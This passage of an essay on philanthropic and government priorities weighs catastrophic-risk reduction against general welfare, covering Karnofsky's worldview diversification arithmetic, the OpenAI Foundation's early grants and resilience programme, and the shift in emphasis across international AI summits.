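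The protein-design model's score depends mostly on who can use it. If its developers gave it only to approved laboratories, much as AI companies have limited access to their strongest computer-security tools, the points lost to harmful use might fall from 4 to 1. With equal weights, its total would then rise from 3.0 to 4.5, enough for second place. Funders can change a tool's score, and paying for access controls or for training officials may do more than switching to another tool.

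The weights given to risk reduction and general welfare are the most contentious part. A funder who counts only people alive today might weight the two about equally, depending on the break-even arithmetic for the projects. A funder who expects humanity to settle other galaxies would give welfare almost no weight. More information about the tools would not resolve that disagreement.

### Splitting a budget between moral outlooks

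Large funders can avoid choosing one set of weights. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defends the Open Philanthropy Project's practice of putting significant resources behind every worldview the organisation found highly plausible. Holden Karnofsky then ran the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, which funded causes as different as pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. He defined a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs, whether about facts, morality or how to deal with uncertainty, that favours one kind of giving.

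His example shows how much can depend on one of them. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, and $100 buys 10,000. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's should therefore think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters should think they do none.

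Karnofsky argued against simply backing the worldview with the highest expected value, because money has diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that spending ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. This weakens the argument that even a 1% chance of being correct is enough to back a worldview that would make a dollar 10,000 times more useful. He didn't object to the gamble itself, since a charity that fails to do any good doesn't go bankrupt.

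Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a grant of a given size does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Suppose also that ten grants under the best worldview do only twice as much good as one. A funder with enough money for ten grants achieves 14 units (5 + 9) by making one grant under each worldview, but only 10 (2 × 5) by putting everything into the best one.

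The case for spreading money is stronger when a funder's estimates may be wrong. Karnofsky imagined that one of the ten, without anyone knowing which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. A funder that spreads its money across all ten is certain to fund the valuable one and can expect about 1,011 units, while a funder that backs only its favourite has a one in ten chance of funding it and can expect about 208.

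Karnofsky gave no formula for dividing money between worldviews, but his guess about diminishing returns implies one if it holds at every level of spending. If a grant under one worldview does twice as much good as the same grant under another, the best division between the two gives the better one 73% of the money. The better one gets 91% if its grants do five times as much good, and about 99.9% if they do 100 times as much.

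The argument's weak point is that it supports a real split only when the worldviews have fairly similar expected value, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He thought the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark", though he found his reasons hard to model formally. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures for the number of future people would disagree and leave almost nothing for cancer screening. Diminishing returns also vary between causes. Karnofsky saw little sign of them in cash transfers to the global poor, so a funder who cares mostly about poverty has less reason to diversify.

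Another of his arguments works even if the worldviews can't be compared. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on each person's most important cause, up to the point where returns fall sharply. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much for their own cause, but everyone else would be far better off. This seems a fair principle for a foundation whose wealth comes from a technology that affects everybody.

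Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing money into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each would depend on how likely the worldview seemed, how much was at stake if it was right, and possible "fairness agreements" between worldviews. A funder would still have to decide what counts as a separate worldview. For example, if some people who favour risk-reducing tools are worried about AI and others about pandemics, the funder would have to decide whether they get one bucket or two.

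Diversifying also has practical benefits. A foundation that already employs experts in several causes can move money quickly if it changes its mind. It can also learn more about its own judgement, because health grants can show within a few years whether its staff pick good projects. A funder that makes only long-shot grants to prevent catastrophes may never see a clear success, even if it chooses well. But these benefits mostly depend on the funder's size, and Karnofsky didn't recommend the approach to somebody giving $100,000 a year.

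Open Philanthropy used simpler rules in 2016. It found that one full-time specialist per cause, with part-time help from one to three others, was usually enough. It roughly compared grants with giving cash directly to poor people. Where that was impossible, it asked whether a grant would substantially strengthen the people and organisations working on the problem. This is easier to judge than how much a grant reduces existential risk, but a grant can strengthen a field that achieves nothing.

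Coefficient Giving has continued to fund both global health and work on catastrophic risk, which fits the principle. It has also paid for the kind of durable work Finnveden recommends. According to his Forethought article, the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, funded FutureSearch, one of the companies whose bots answered Scott Alexander's questions, to develop tests of AI forecasting.

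### What the OpenAI Foundation has funded

The OpenAI Foundation has much more money and a shorter record. It received a 26% stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The stake was worth about $130 billion, and in October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion, roughly a fifth of that, to health and AI resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the pledge had no time frame, so it is hard to say how much it commits the foundation to spend in any year.

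In March 2026, the foundation made a more definite promise, to invest at least $1 billion within a year. That would be more than a hundred times the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba explains how the foundation chose its work on risk. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing. He says early OpenAI staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but the foundation now sees that as one part of a larger problem. He would start with four areas where the risks are large and near-term and where work could have an immediate impact: engineered pandemics, computer security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

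His reasons match several of the criteria. In computer security, he would concentrate on organisations that can't afford to defend themselves, a choice based on counterfactual speed-up. In biology, he favours protection that works against any pathogen, including cleaner indoor air, which would also prevent ordinary illness. AI companies already spend heavily on model safety, so he wants more independent evaluators and public infrastructure. He includes research on young people's use of AI for different reasons, since most of its likely benefits are to learning and mental health.

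The table shows grants that the foundation had announced or was preparing by 1 October 2026. The sums leave out its separate programme on jobs and the economy.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million in April, more than $125 million in September | Research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and public health data |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million, which the foundation was still finalising when Zaremba wrote | Work on the risks of AI |
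| Community grants | $50 million | Local services, arts and journalism |

These programmes total at least $405 million, or about 40% of the $1 billion goal, if the two health announcements cover different grants. Roughly 63% of the money for the two areas in the $25 billion pledge went to health and 37% to resilience. This split is fairly even by the standards of most charities, but it covers only the first few months and may not last.

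Zaremba doesn't explain why resilience should get that share, or what would change it. The foundation may have found good health projects sooner, or it may be following something like worldview diversification without using the term. Without stated reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the division reflects a view about the size of catastrophic risk or the order in which the foundation hired its staff.

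Zaremba's four starting areas do not include forecasting and coordination tools, although these are central to the case for building risk-reducing tools first. The OpenAI Foundation did announce AI forecasting for smallholder farmers in September 2026, but this mainly improves general welfare. Zaremba says the resilience programme will expand, so the omission may be temporary.

In its community grants, the OpenAI Foundation states its priorities but leaves most of the detailed choices to others. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 non-profits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C. They may spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products or any other AI. This approach follows a temporary board's advice to consult communities about how AI affects them. Local groups know better than a foundation which services their town needs, but they have little reason to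 prepare for a global catastrophe.

The foundation also plans to give grantees computing power and access to AI models. OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* describes this as potentially one of the most important ways to improve AI resilience, which fits Forethought's expectation that computing power will increasingly replace human effort. The foundation is looking for someone to explore deals to buy or rent computing power, secure access to models and manage the relationship with OpenAI. Grantees who study OpenAI's models may hesitate to criticise the company if they depend on it for access. Renting computing power from other suppliers would reduce that dependence, but they would still need OpenAI's permission to examine its private models.

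Grants are also a small part of the foundation's influence, because its board controls the company. Brian Mittendorf, who studies non-profits at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters as much as how the money is spent. A decision to delay a dangerous model, or to train one that gives better policy advice, could easily affect both goals more than a year of grants.

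### Governments and the AI summits

Governments rarely frame their AI priorities as a choice between reducing risk and improving welfare. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up research by combining the US Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform. He told the energy secretary to list at least 20 challenges of national importance in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. His stated aims included faster discovery, national security, plentiful energy and higher productivity.

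Most of these aims concern direct benefits, although national security overlaps with preventing catastrophe. They give officials no clear way to compare a project that makes energy cheaper with one that detects new pathogens. Biotechnology can also be used to cause harm.

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Companies have some reason to pay for that research themselves, so how much the fund speeds up progress depends on whether it supports work they would neglect.

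The international AI summits show a clearer change in emphasis. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration warning that the most capable AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Seoul summit in May 2024 put innovation and inclusion alongside safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of its seven themes, and the others included jobs and skills, science, economic development and wider access to computing power.

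The priorities depended partly on who set the agenda. The Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country, and India presented it as a chance to turn promises into results for people who had gained little from AI. A government whose citizens lack doctors and teachers can take catastrophic risk seriously and still put direct benefits first, especially if a few foreign companies control the most dangerous systems. Such a government has more influence over whether its schools get AI tutors than over how an American company trains its next model.

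The change of name is weak evidence about spending. Britain launched the Alignment Project five months after the Paris summit, and the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park was still appearing in 2026. A better way to compare priorities would be to add up what each government spends on protective tools and on tools for health, education and growth. That would be difficult for programmes such as the Genesis Mission, because researchers may use the same supercomputer to develop a vaccine one week and a battery the next.
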